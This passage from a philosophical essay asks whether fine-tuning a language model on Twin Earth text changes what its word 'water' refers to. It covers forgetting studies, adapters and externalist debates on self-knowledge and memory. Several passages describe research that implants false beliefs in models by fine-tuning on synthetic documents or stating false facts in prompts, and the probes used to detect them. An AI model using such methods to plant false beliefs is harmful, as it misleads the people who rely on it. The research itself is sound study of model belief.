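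To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues copied it at various points in this training. They briefly retrained each copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so a copy could answer them only if it had kept the facts. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and a copy from the end of training still scored 96 percent. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the model had kept most of its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to the task.

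This method would be awkward to use on the switched model. Retraining it on old questions means giving it more Earth text, which might switch the word's reference back. If the model then produced "Water is H2O", we wouldn't know whether the old meaning had survived or the retraining had restored it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe a method that requires no old text in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, so nobody in A shared a home town with anybody in B. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from B's list. The model's recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered while it was still training only on the new people, and then declined slowly.

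Palit and colleagues explain this with a much simpler network, in which each fact has an internal state that leads to its answer. The facts have something in common, since people ask about everyone's home town in the same way. Training on the new facts therefore changes the states of the old ones too:

change in an old fact's state ≈ −α × average error gradient on the new facts

Here α measures how much the facts have in common. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all their states move together towards the new answers. This hides the old answers but mostly preserves the differences between the facts, which the network needs to tell them apart. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shared movement interferes with the new answers too, and training partly undoes it. Smaller changes to the states of individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow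 decline.

They also tested a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B. Fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix in many directions, and they subtracted only the change along the direction in which it had changed most. This brought back most of the old facts that the model had stopped producing, whereas subtracting a change of the same size in a random direction had no effect. When the new facts were about real products, the old facts never came back during training, but the subtraction restored most of them.

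These results count against the idea that a model can hold only one planet's information. They do not refute Ludlow, who could agree that the traveller's brain still stores what he learned on Earth but deny that this information is still about H2O. A network that still links the spelling "water" to the spelling "H2O" has kept an association, but whether it has also kept a concept depends on the theory of content.

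The facts about the new people in these experiments also don't contradict what the model knew about the old ones. In the stated case, Twin Earth text gives a different answer to a question the model could already answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied such conflicts in *Believe It or Not*. One experiment used the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They had another model write documents, such as news articles and textbooks, as if the claim were true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, on 40,000 of these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages.

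The fine-tuned models repeated such claims and also used them when writing software and when estimating quantities that the claims affected only indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. The models mostly maintained the claims even when a prompt stated that their recent training had been false, or when another model argued against the claims for four turns.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true or false. Probes trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in it, still picked out most of the false ones but missed the most plausible, such as claims about recent events.

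Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. "Water is XYZ" would presumably be such a claim for a model pretrained on Earth text. Twin Earth text might implant it more firmly, because all the chemistry in that text would agree with it. If it didn't, the switched model might answer "XYZ" to some questions and "H2O" to others, which would look more like adding a new meaning than replacing the old one.

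None of these experiments can show whether the old meaning survives in the silent case, where every probe and recovery test would give the same result for the switched model and the control.

### A false belief about water or a true one about twin water?

When the switched model outputs "Water is XYZ", it may have a false belief about water or a true belief about twin water. ("Belief" here loosely means whatever plays a similar role in a model.) A test that distinguishes the two would be useful.

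Slocum and colleagues gave a model a false belief about cakes, but nobody would say they changed what "cake" refers to. Suppose researchers on Earth used their method to implant the claim that water is XYZ, and their invented documents happened to match, word for word, what people on Twin Earth had written about their own liquid. Two copies of the pretrained model, each fine-tuned on one set of documents, would end up with the same weights. The copy trained on the invented documents would have a false belief about water, because the word "water" in those documents came from speakers on Earth. If training on Twin Earth text can change a word's reference, the other copy could have a true belief about twin water.

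The two copies differ in who wrote the documents and what those people were writing about. Questioning the copies or using a probe would not reveal this difference.

Knowing that the text came from Twin Earth isn't enough to settle what the model's word "water" refers to. When the model first processes the sentence "water is XYZ", the word presumably still refers to H2O, just as the traveller's does when he arrives. If the model learns the sentence quickly but the word's reference changes slowly, the sentence will first express a false belief about water and later a true one about twin water, even though the model's answers stay the same. On Field's account, the sentence could be neither true nor false for a time in between.

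Some questions might still help us work out which meaning the model uses. We could tell it that chemists have analysed the liquid in a certain lake and found it to be H2O, then ask whether the lake contains water. If the model still uses "water" for H2O and has merely been misinformed about it, it should say yes and give up the claim that water is XYZ. If it now uses "water" for twin water, it should say that the lake contains something else. Putnam's own argument depends on how speakers would classify such samples.

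But the copy trained on invented documents would give the same answer as the copy trained on Twin Earth text, so the test cannot show which liquid the word refers to, and an externalist should not expect it to. It can still show whether a model treats "XYZ" as a fixed part of what counts as water or as something the model could be wrong about.

### Meanings that can be switched off

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned their models with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. For each matrix W₀ that the method adjusts, it trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

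W = W₀ + *s* · BA

The adapter is on when *s* is 1 and off when *s* is 0. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter whose matrices are 16 numbers wide adds only 131,072, less than 1 percent as many.

Suppose the engineers put everything the model learns from Twin Earth text into an adapter. With the adapter off, they have exactly the pretrained model, whose "water" refers to H2O, and with it on, they have a switched model, whose "water" may refer to twin water. They could turn the adapter on or off between questions. Training it may take a long time, but after that each change in content would be immediate, whereas no one describes the traveller's change as immediate.

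Both meanings are available on demand, but this supports the addition view only if a single model has both, because that view is about a single thinker who has both concepts. It is at least as natural to say that the engineers have two models that share most of their weights, each with one meaning for "water", just as a person who keeps an English and a Twin English dictionary on the same shelf has two dictionaries, not one ambiguous one.

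Being removable doesn't make adapters special either. After ordinary fine-tuning, anyone who kept the old weights can calculate the difference

Δ = θ_switched − θ₀

and subtract it, which switches off everything the model learned from Twin Earth text. Palit and colleagues removed only part of such a difference, and their edited model recalled more of the old facts than the original run had at the same level of success on the new ones. If having an adapter were enough for the old meaning to survive, it would survive in every fine-tuned model whose makers had kept a backup. It is more accurate to say that it survives in the backup.

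Adapters also allow cases with no human parallel. Engineers can set *s* to 0.5, which gives a model that nobody trained in that form. Partial reference may best describe its "water", though Field's account gives no threshold for *s* below which the word would refer only to H2O again.

### Prompts from one planet

A better case for the addition view comes from conversation. Gibbons imagines someone with two look-alike cousins, both called Vinnie, one on each side of the family. He has met both but thinks they are the same man. At dinner, his mother's relatives are discussing a wedding. He remembers seeing Vinnie dance at it and says, "Vinnie sure can dance." He means the cousin on his mother's side. Later, while discussing a party with his father's relatives, he says the same words about the other cousin. Each time, the conversation and his memory are both about the same cousin, even though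 he doesn't realize there are two.

Boghossian describes the traveller in much the same way. His old concept is active when he remembers Earth, and his new one when he thinks about his present surroundings. For a language model, the prompt might determine which concept is active. In the stated case, we could begin a prompt with a page from an Earth chemistry textbook or one from Twin Earth, then ask what water is made of. If the model answers "H2O" after the first and "XYZ" after the second, it has kept both planets' chemistry and uses the one that matches the prompt.

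Models can learn to make such changes. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, they stated the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They also included ordinary questions without a stated fact, so that the model would still answer as it had before when no fact was stated. After training, they stated false facts that the model had not been trained on.

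They counted how often the model acted on such a fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was originally 9 percent, rising to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared no more strongly in the model's internal activity than they did with true facts. However, it gave up the stated facts under pressure more readily than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

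This shows that the same weights can produce incompatible answers to the same question, depending on the prompt. The addition view requires something like this, but it also requires the two answers to be about different things. If the prompt states that water is XYZ and the model answers accordingly, the model may just have a temporary false belief about water. Sutradhar and Roger wrote their prompts on Earth, and nothing in their experiment connects the model to another liquid.

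Gibbons's example has such a connection, because each remark comes from a memory of one cousin. A model's answer sometimes has a similarly definite source, as when it describes a flood that only Twin Earth text reported. But when the model says that plants need water, it relies on weights shaped by both planets' texts. Gibbons discusses a similar case in a note, where someone believes that his cousin Vinnie is a lawyer partly because of what he learned about one cousin and partly because of what he learned about the other. Gibbons allows that this belief may not be definitely about either man, and he recommends Field's account for it.

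The addition view is therefore most plausible in the stated case, where the model has learned two different chemistries and a prompt can call up one of them. In the silent case, a prompt's wording can't show which planet the conversation is on, since people on Twin Earth call their planet "Earth" and may print the same newspapers as we do. If fine-tuning has changed the word's reference at all, partial reference fits this case better than two separate meanings. It also handles the gardener on Earth sensibly, because if he asks whether his tomato plant needs water and the model says yes, the answer is true whichever liquid we take the word to refer to.

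## Does the model know what its word means after the switch?

Suppose that fine-tuning on Twin Earth text has completely changed what "water" refers to in the switched model, from H2O to twin water. In the silent case, the switched model explains what it means by the word exactly as the control model does, although the control's "water" still refers to H2O. This may seem to show that neither model knows which liquid it means. Philosophers have debated the same conclusion about the human traveller since Burge's 1988 paper.

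### Telling two thoughts apart

The simplest argument that the traveller doesn't know his own thoughts is that he knows too little about the surroundings that help determine them. Moya, in *Externalism, Inclusion, and Knowledge of Content*, replies that people often know one thing without knowing what it depends on. A person can know that she exists without first finding out anything about her parents, even though she wouldn't exist without them. She can also recognise a triangle without knowing that its angles add up to 180 degrees.

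A stronger argument concerns the ability to tell thoughts apart:

1. After the switch, the thought that the traveller expresses with "water is wet" is about twin water. On Earth, the thought he expressed with those words was about water.
2. Nothing he can notice without investigating his surroundings distinguishes the two thoughts.
3. He therefore cannot tell from the armchair which of them he is having.
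4. To know which thought he is having, he must be able to tell it apart from every relevant alternative.
5. For someone who has been moved between the planets, the other thought is a relevant alternative.
6. He therefore does not know from the armchair which thought he is having.

The restriction to relevant alternatives comes from *Content and Self-Knowledge*, where Boghossian compares the traveller to a woman holding a dime. She can know by looking that it is a dime, even if she couldn't tell it from every imaginable counterfeit. But if there is a lot of counterfeit money in the area, she has to rule out that her coin is fake before she knows it is real, even if she has never heard of the counterfeits or lacks the concept of counterfeit money. By the same reasoning, the traveller has to rule out the other thought even though he doesn't know about the switches.

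In the silent case, the second step holds more strictly for the two models than for any person. Suppose we ask each model whether its word "water" refers to the liquid that the people who wrote its pretraining text drank. The correct answer is yes for the control model and no for the switched model, but both give the same answer, so no prompt can get a correct yes or no from both.

### Thoughts that report themselves

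Burge accepts that the traveller can't tell the two thoughts apart, but argues that he still knows what he is thinking. Consider the judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." Nobody can make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so it is true whenever someone makes it. The thought about water is part of the judgement, so whatever determines the content of the thought also determines the content of the judgement. The traveller therefore judges correctly both on Earth, where he is thinking about water, and after the switch, when he is thinking about twin water.

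"Thinking" here means only having the thought in mind, which someone can do without believing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The phrase "with this very thought" is a problem because it seems to tie the judgement only to itself. According to the encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments*, Burge could drop the phrase and rely on the judgement's structure. Writing "I am thinking that water is wet" requires writing "water is wet", and the judgement plausibly contains the thought in a similar way.

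Boghossian objects that few judgements about one's own mind work like this. Someone can judge that she wants a glass of water without wanting one. She can also be wrong about what she was thinking a moment ago, since that earlier thought is not part of her present judgement. But knowing what one has just thought seems a central case of self-knowledge, and Burge's account doesn't explain it.

He also argues that knowing one's own mind is ordinarily a "cognitive achievement", meaning that it depends on evidence. The judgement "I am here now", by contrast, is true whenever someone makes it and requires no evidence. A woman who wakes up in a locked van can make it truly without knowing where she is. If all self-knowledge were like that, Boghossian says, we would not expect people to learn more about their thoughts by paying closer attention to them, or adults to report their inner states better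 than children do. It would also be hard to explain how people overlook or misjudge what is in their own minds. He then argues, from what the traveller will remember the next day, that Burge's special judgements are not knowledge at all.

Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens (1994) defended Burge by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge that the traveller might have. As Moya reports, someone has knowledge of content if she knows the contents of her current thoughts directly, without inferring them from observations of her surroundings. She has comparative knowledge if, for any two of her thoughts, she can know in the same direct way whether they have the same content. Falvey and Owens concede that the traveller lacks comparative knowledge, but add that people lack it whether or not externalism is true. For example, a cook who hasn't realised that "cilantro" and "coriander" name the same herb may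 believe she has two different thoughts when both have the same content.

Moya is not convinced by examples of this kind. He imagines Andrew, who thinks that "physician" means the same as "physicist". Andrew believes that his thought "Mary is a physician" differs from his thought "Mary is a doctor", and Moya thinks Andrew may well be right. This reply is harder to apply to the traveller, who has no mistaken belief about a word's dictionary definition that could make his two thoughts different.

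Anthony Brueckner argued that someone who lacks comparative knowledge also lacks knowledge of content. Let "water₁" stand for the traveller's Earth concept and "water₂" for his Twin Earth concept. If he knew that he was thinking that water₁ is wet, he could infer that he was not instead thinking that water₂ is wet. But he can't know the second thing by reflection alone, so he doesn't know the first either. The argument relies on the principle that if someone knows one thing and can see that another follows from it, he knows the other too. Some philosophers reject that principle. Others say that the traveller may ignore water₂ because it is not a relevant alternative, but this is harder to defend for someone who has actually been switched.

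Falvey and Owens also have a reply to the argument from relevant alternatives. Moya compares the traveller to a person who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms". Even when she is right about an elm, she doesn't know that it is one, because she would have said the same of a beech. But she would have been wrong about the beech, whereas if the traveller had been thinking about twin water, he would have judged, correctly, that he was thinking about twin water. Moya says that he would still think, mistakenly, that his thought had the same content as it has now. That mistake requires comparing two situations, and the judgement Burge describes involves no comparison. The argument therefore gives a good reason to deny the traveller comparative knowledge, but a weaker one to deny that he knows, in Burge's limited sense, what he is thinking.

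### "By 'water' I mean water"

A language model can easily produce a similar report about its words, such as "By 'water' I mean water." The sentence mentions the word in quotation marks, then uses it to give its meaning. The report is true both before fine-tuning, when it means that the model's word refers to H2O, and after a complete switch, when it means that the word refers to twin water.

Under Field's rule, the sentence is true even if the word partly refers to both liquids for a time during the switch, because on each reading the word refers to the liquid named at the end of the sentence. The model could repeat the sentence after every fine-tuning update without saying anything false, and nothing in the model would have to detect the change.

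Philosophers call the step from a quoted word to the same word without its quotation marks "disquotation". Disquotation may seem too easy to count as knowing what a word means. A short program could print "By 'ineffable' I mean ineffable" and do the same for every other word in a dictionary. The sentences might all be true, if the program's words have their ordinary English meanings, but nobody would say that the program knew what "ineffable" means.

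*Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority* (McCullagh, 2002) shows that people can be in a similar position. In Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, Perry, one of two criminals planning a robbery, says, "The ineffable happens." His partner, Dick, later complains that Perry uses "hundred-dollar words he doesn't half know the meaning of". Perry seems to think that "ineffable" means something like "unexpected", yet he can certainly say that by "ineffable" he means ineffable.

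Perry would also pass a test that McCullagh finds in the philosopher Donald Davidson's work. On Davidson's account, someone knows what he means by "Wagner died happy" because he can say that his utterance is true if and only if Wagner died happy. Almost anyone who can talk can do this. McCullagh objects that if nobody could fail the test, it is hard to see why people ever began to distinguish speakers who know what they are saying from those who don't.

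A good language model does much better than Perry. It can explain that something ineffable is too great or too strange to put into words, and it can correct someone who confuses the word with "unexpected". It knows what "water" means in the same way, if it knows anything at all, because it can distinguish water from gin and describe what happens when each freezes. This ability, which the short program lacks, supports the model's report that by "water" it means water. But in the silent case, the control model has exactly the same ability. Competence with the word can therefore explain how a model could know that it means water rather than gin, but not how the switched model could know that it means twin water rather than water.

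The report is also guaranteed to be true only for the word as the model uses it in that sentence. Suppose the engineers put the Twin Earth training into an adapter. With the adapter off, the model tells a gardener that tomatoes need water. The engineers then turn the adapter on, and the gardener asks what the model meant by "water" in its last answer. The model replies, "I meant water." If the adapter changes what the word refers to, this reply is false, because the reply would mean that the earlier answer was about twin water. The earlier answer is still in the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show which weights produced it. Boghossian's point about knowing what one thought a moment ago applies here too.

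In this case, the switched model can give a more informative report, such as "By 'water' I mean a liquid made of XYZ." But it would give the same report whether it had a true belief about twin water or a false one about water, so the report doesn't show that the model knows which liquid it means.

### What requires thoughts and what requires only words

Burge was writing about thoughts, and a language model may not have any. The sentence "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the words "water is wet", but that doesn't guarantee that anyone is thinking that water is wet. If a factory prints the sentence on a mug, it isn't true of the mug, because the mug has no thoughts. If models have no thoughts either, the sentence is also false of a model that produces it.

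"By 'water' I mean water" requires less, but perhaps still too much. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that a model means anything by a word, because they think it lacks the necessary intentions. The sentence "In this sentence, 'water' refers to water" avoids the problem, since it is true if the model's words refer at all, even if the model has no thoughts or intentions. On Koch's account, for instance, it could be true both before and after a switch even if the model had no mental states.

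McCullagh distinguishes two kinds of self-knowledge, both undemanding by design. Someone who makes a statement thereby has statement-knowledge of it, and someone who has a thought thereby has thought-knowledge of it. What someone states can differ from what he believes, as when Perry stated that the ineffable happens while trying to express his belief that the unexpected happens. A model that could make statements without having thoughts would have only statement-knowledge. But McCullagh defined both kinds for people, so the definitions don't settle whether a model's output counts as a statement.

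Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires believing it. If a model has no beliefs, it doesn't know what its words mean after the switch, but it didn't know before fine-tuning either. We can still ask how reliable its reports are, as we can for any system that produces meaningful sentences. The switched model's disquotational report is certain to be true. But if it has to say which of the two liquids its word refers to, its answer is no better a guide than the control model's identical answer.

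If models have something like beliefs, the dispute about the traveller applies to them almost unchanged, and the answer depends largely on what justifies a belief. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gibbons among those who take this view of self-verifying judgements, which can't be false. A rival view holds that whatever justifies a belief must be inside the thinker. Mulnix, in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, argues that this view is hard to combine with externalism, because the traveller's inner state would be the same whichever liquid he was thinking about. In the silent case, anything inside the switched model that might justify a belief that its "water" refers to twin water is also inside the control model, where that belief would be false.

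Burge has another argument that the traveller is entitled to his reports. People can examine their own reasons only if they know which thoughts they are examining, so anyone who reasons critically must be entitled to rely on her judgements about her thoughts. Christopher Peacocke asked whether this reverses the order of explanation, since perhaps she can use those judgements in her reasoning only because she is already entitled to them. Models can also write out a chain of reasoning and correct a faulty step, but the corrected text doesn't show that they have examined their own thoughts, which they would have to do to gain Burge's kind of entitlement.

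### How far-fetched is a switch?

In 1992, Ted Warfield argued that externalism is compatible with armchair knowledge of our own thoughts, since most people have never been to Twin Earth. A driver can know that she is looking at a barn without ruling out that it is a painted front, unless the area is full of painted fronts. Likewise, someone who has lived only on Earth can know that he is thinking about water without ruling out that he has been switched. Someone who has been switched may lack this knowledge, but his case shows only that externalism doesn't guarantee that people know their own thoughts.

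Peter Ludlow answered in 1995 that real switches are common. An American who moves to Britain may talk about salads for years without noticing that "chicory" and "endive" have swapped meanings there. If she defers to the people around her, what she means by "chicory" may change too. Ludlow thought this could happen whenever people move between groups that use a word differently. It might happen even to philosophers, because different circles use "pragmatism" for different but similar doctrines. If switches are common, the possibility of a switch may be a relevant alternative even for words that have not switched, just as widespread counterfeiting casts doubt on genuine coins.

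Keith Butler suggested colas as another example. A company may sell slightly different drinks under the same name in Europe and America, and a customer who regularly drinks both might acquire two concepts without knowing it. Henry Jackman, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, replies that the name more plausibly refers to whatever that company makes, regardless of the recipe. He also thinks that an American in England would not switch to the English meaning of "chicory" just because she was willing to accept correction from the English. She might switch if she talked about chicory a great deal there and hardly at all in America, but if she kept travelling back and forth, the word's meaning would probably become indeterminate.

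Jackman adds that giving up externalism would make matters worse. After the doctor corrects Burge's arthritis patient, whom Jackman calls Bert, Bert will say that he used to have a false belief about arthritis. Many critics of externalism say that his old belief was true because it involved a different concept, which the correction replaced. On their view, Bert is wrong about what he used to think, and people make similar mistakes whenever they accept correction about a word. Fine-tuning constantly corrects a model's use of words, so these critics would have to say that the model's concepts often change without its answers indicating the change.

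Warfield replied to Ludlow that even frequent switches would not make externalism and armchair knowledge incompatible, because both could be true in a possible world where switches are rare. Ludlow thought it troubling enough if they were not both true in our world. He seems right, because people want to know whether they actually know their own thoughts.

Retraining a language model makes a twin meaning relevant only if the new text comes from people who use the word for something else and doesn't make the difference clear. Most fine-tuning text fails the first condition for nearly all words. For example, training a model on more medical records or computer code from Earth gives it no reason to doubt what it means by "water". Companies routinely retrain models, whereas few people move to a country where their words mean something else, but that doesn't by itself show that switches are more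 relevant for models than for people.

How relevant a switch is also depends on which words we consider together. Suppose a company pretrains a model on American text and fine-tunes it on British text. Of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, 20 have swapped referents, as "chicory" and "endive" have. The chance that a word picked at random is one of them is 1 in 2,500, which seems low enough to ignore, but the chance is much higher if we consider only the names of salad greens. The driver's case has the same difficulty, since someone has to decide how large an area to search for painted barns.

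Pretraining text already mixes British and American sources, so a model's "chicory" will probably be ambiguous from the start, even without a later switch. A traveller who has lived in only one country doesn't have this problem with her own word. But recipes and gardening guides often describe the two greens, so the model may learn that the word has two uses and ask which one the user means. Ludlow's traveller goes wrong because she hasn't learned about the second use.

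The thought experiment is different because engineers can copy a model as often as they like. Suppose they run a thousand copies of the switched model and a thousand of the control on the same computers. In the silent case, nothing in a conversation would show which kind of copy was answering. Each copy would be like a barn in a district where half the barns are painted fronts, so the other liquid would be a highly relevant alternative. Routine retraining makes switches more relevant for actual models than for people, but only for words like "chicory", and only when the text doesn't reveal the difference.

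### Knowing what one means, and for what purpose

Goldberg pointed out that even if switches are rare, Warfield's defence makes knowledge of one's own thoughts depend on luck in one's surroundings. On an account based on relevant alternatives, a person can lose this knowledge just because switches have become common around her. This conflicts with Descartes's conviction, which many people share, that we would know what we were thinking even if an evil demon were deceiving us about everything else.

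Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, tries to save part of Descartes's view of self-knowledge. He argues that Burge's approach shows at most that someone can know *that* she is thinking "water is wet", whereas the slow-switching argument is about whether she knows *what* she is thinking. But whether someone knows what something is depends on the purpose of the question. A householder knows who is at the door if she knows it is the plumber she called, but a police officer with a warrant for his arrest may need to know his name.

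The traveller doesn't know what he is thinking if his purpose is to tell water from twin water, but he may know it for another purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sceptic who challenges him to name one thing he knows with certainty. The traveller can answer that he is thinking that water is wet. This can't be false, so it meets the challenge even if he can't tell which liquid his thought is about. Parent also holds that someone can know that her thought is about water without knowing that water exists.

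This fits models well, because the purpose can come from the person who asks. When a model tells a gardener to give a plant two litres, he may want to know whether it means water or liquid fertiliser. The switched model can tell him, and its answer will serve him on either planet. But if a shipping company carries both planets' "water" and asks the model which tanker to unload, the model's understanding of the word will not help, because in the silent case it knows nothing that applies to only one of the two liquids. We can say that the model knows what it means when it advises the gardener but not when it advises the shipping company, without supposing that anything in it has changed.

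Parent concedes that the traveller can't tell the two liquids apart by reflection alone. A sceptic may object that this gives up the point in dispute, which was whether the traveller knows which liquid he is thinking about. But Parent denies only that the sceptic's purpose should decide every question about what someone knows. That seems reasonable, since hardly anyone who asks what a person means by "water" wants to rule out XYZ.

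### Does the sceptic's argument undermine itself?

Gary Ebbs made a different objection, which is that the sceptic may be unable to state the argument coherently. Someone who wants to show that nobody has armchair knowledge of their thoughts, if externalism is true, must apply the argument to himself. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has to accept three claims:

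- If I am on Twin Earth, my sentence "water is scrumptious" expresses the thought that twin water is scrumptious.
- If I am on Earth, my sentence "water is scrumptious" expresses the thought that water is scrumptious.
- I cannot know from the armchair which of these thoughts my sentence expresses.

Ebbs noticed that the claim about Earth ends with the words whose meaning the sceptic says he doesn't know. If the sceptic can't know what thought "water is scrumptious" expresses, he can't know what that claim means either, so he can hardly be justified in accepting it. But he needs the claim to reach his conclusion.

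Brueckner replied that the sceptic can know the claim is true without knowing exactly what it means. Whatever "water" refers to, the sentence "water is scrumptious" expresses the thought that water is scrumptious. The same disquotation kept the model's report true. Ebbs answered with what he called "weird worlds". In one such world, a sceptic is surrounded by H2O and calls it "water", but uses the name "Earth" for Twin Earth. When he makes the claim about Earth, it means that if he is on Twin Earth, his sentence expresses a thought about H2O. That is false, and he can't rule out by reflection alone that he lives in such a world.

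Brueckner then gave the sceptic an argument that doesn't need the disputed claim. Either the sentence "water is scrumptious" expresses the thought the sceptic believes it does, or it doesn't. If it does, the claim about Earth is true and the original argument stands. If it doesn't, he has a false belief about what he is thinking, so he doesn't know what he is thinking. Ebbs replied that the sceptic still has no reason to believe he can't tell which thought he is having. The sceptic's reason was that the sentence might express a different thought from the one it expresses on Earth, but that relies on the claim about Earth, which he can no longer take for granted.

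Ebbs's last reply has some force against a sceptic who doubts his own words, but much less against someone who describes a switch from outside. The engineers know which text they used for each stage of training. They can say that the model's word has changed reference, and that nothing inside the model reveals the change, without doubting what they mean by "water". A philosopher on Earth can say the same about the traveller. But neither the engineers nor the philosopher can go on to conclude that nobody, themselves included, knows what they are thinking.

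If the model writes out the sceptic's argument about itself, a case like Ebbs's weird world may actually arise. Twin Earthians also call their planet "Earth", so that name could undergo a slow switch too, but not necessarily at the same time as "water". If "water" switches first, then for part of fine-tuning it will refer to twin water while "Earth" still refers to our planet. In the model's output, the claim about Earth would then mean that if the model is on our planet, its sentence expresses a thought about twin water. That is false by the standard Ebbs applies to his weird world.

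## What happens to what the model learned before the switch?

Before fine-tuning on Twin Earth text, the model can produce many true sentences about particular lakes, rivers and floods on Earth. Afterwards it may still produce the same sentences. But if "water" now refers to twin water, some of them may no longer be true, and it is unclear in what sense the model retains what it learned. The memories of Burge's traveller raise the same problem, which Boghossian used to argue that the traveller never knew his own thoughts.

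### The memory argument

Burge held that the traveller knows what he is thinking while he thinks it, because judgements such as "I am thinking that water is wet" verify themselves. He also admitted that a traveller who later learned of the switches might be unable to say whether he had been thinking about water or twin water the day before. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian found this combination puzzling, since the traveller seems to lose something he knew although his memory is perfect. Peter Ludlow put the argument into steps in 1995, and Kraay discusses it in roughly this form:

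1. If the traveller forgets nothing, he still knows after the switch whatever he knew before it.
2. The traveller forgets nothing.
3. After the switch, he does not know that he was thinking that water is wet.
4. So he did not know it before the switch either.

Boghossian takes it as obvious that people keep what they know unless they forget it. He also thinks we can stipulate that the traveller forgets nothing, because it would be odd if thoughts that depend on a person's surroundings were easy to know but hard to remember. Finally, he assumes the replacement view, on which the traveller loses the concept of water after the switch and so cannot judge that he was thinking about water.

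The argument seems to lead to implausible conclusions. *A Defense of Presentist Externalism* (de Sá Pereira, 2016) applies it to the traveller's knowledge that water is wet, instead of his knowledge of his own thoughts. The same steps then imply that he never knew on Earth that water is wet, although he had bathed in it for years. Sven Bernecker rephrased the argument in terms of representing something instead of knowing it, and de Sá Pereira changes this to truly representing it. It then follows that the traveller never had a true thought about water, because he will later be unable to have one. It is hard to believe that a move next year could determine whether he is thinking about water today. So at least one premise is probably false, but philosophers disagree about which.

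### Does memory follow the traveller?

Ludlow rejected the platitude. He held that what a memory is about depends on the person's surroundings when they remember it, so the traveller's memories of water become memories of twin water. The traveller therefore loses his old knowledge even though nothing has gone wrong in his brain.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tye defended the same view of memory using the sentence in which the traveller compares the water he drinks now with the water he once drank with gin. The comparison seems to require that he is talking about the same liquid throughout. He now drinks twin water, so Tye concluded that the traveller's memory must be about twin water too.

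Heal reversed the argument by starting from the memory, but each reading makes half of the traveller's sentence false. If "water" refers to twin water throughout, as on Tye's reading, the comparison is preserved but the traveller is wrong about the past, since he mixed his gin with H2O. If it refers to H2O throughout, he is wrong about the present.

Frank Hofmann raised a general form of this problem for Ludlow, objecting that true memories would become false. Ludlow answered that no single memory changes its truth value, because a new memory replaces the old one and can be just as reliable in the surroundings where it occurs. Kraay tests this answer on a simple case. On Earth, someone thinks that water is wet, and a little later he correctly recalls having thought so. After the switch, he recalls having thought that twin water is wet. Twin water is wet, but he wasn't thinking that, so his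 recollection is false. It is hard to see how it could be a reliable source of knowledge about the earlier thought.

Ludlow and Bernecker replied that memory serves to supply information about the past in terms that suit the present. If someone learned on Earth that people can drown in water, he should believe on Twin Earth that they can drown in twin water. This account works well for general beliefs but badly for memories of particular events. By 1999, Ludlow accepted that a traveller who remembers falling into "water" on Earth has a literally false belief, though perhaps a useful one.

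De Sá Pereira agrees with Ludlow about memory but thinks the appeal to usefulness is weak. During a drought, an old elephant has to remember where the herd once found H2O, so one could argue just as well that survival depends on keeping the old content, though the elephant would presumably walk to the same place whatever its memory was about. He offers an example from his own life instead. As a boy he believed, like most people around him, that an "ounce" was a single species of big cat, and he once followed the tracks of a brown one, which was a puma. Decades later, after he had learned that jaguars and pumas are different species, he pointed to a jaguar in a zoo and told his son that he had once followed the footprints of that animal. On his account, he misremembered even though he had forgotten nothing. But his memory could still have been about the puma, and the mistake may lie in what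 he said about the jaguar in front of him.

### Losing knowledge, or keeping it

Anthony Brueckner first suggested that a change of concept is a kind of forgetting. If so, we can't stipulate that the traveller has forgotten nothing. Kraay finds this strained, because we wouldn't say that a patient had merely forgotten things if a botched operation destroyed much of his memory. The traveller's failure also comes from something outside his control.

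Bernecker's way of drawing the distinction is more helpful. Forgetting is narrow when the brain loses information, and wide when the brain keeps the information but a change of surroundings gives the person different concepts. The traveller forgets nothing in the narrow sense, but the platitude that people keep their knowledge unless they forget it is plausible only if forgetting includes the wide kind. The memory argument works only if "forget" means the same thing in both premises, and no single meaning makes both true.

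Brueckner also pointed out that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows that there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when she enters a district full of painted barn fronts. Brueckner applied this idea to a traveller who loses an Earth concept and regains it after moving back. The traveller may then really remember what he once thought but not know that he thought it, because he can't rule out a switch. Kraay doubts that this is a memory. The traveller has the right concept again only because someone happened to move him back, so it looks like luck that his statement about the past is true.

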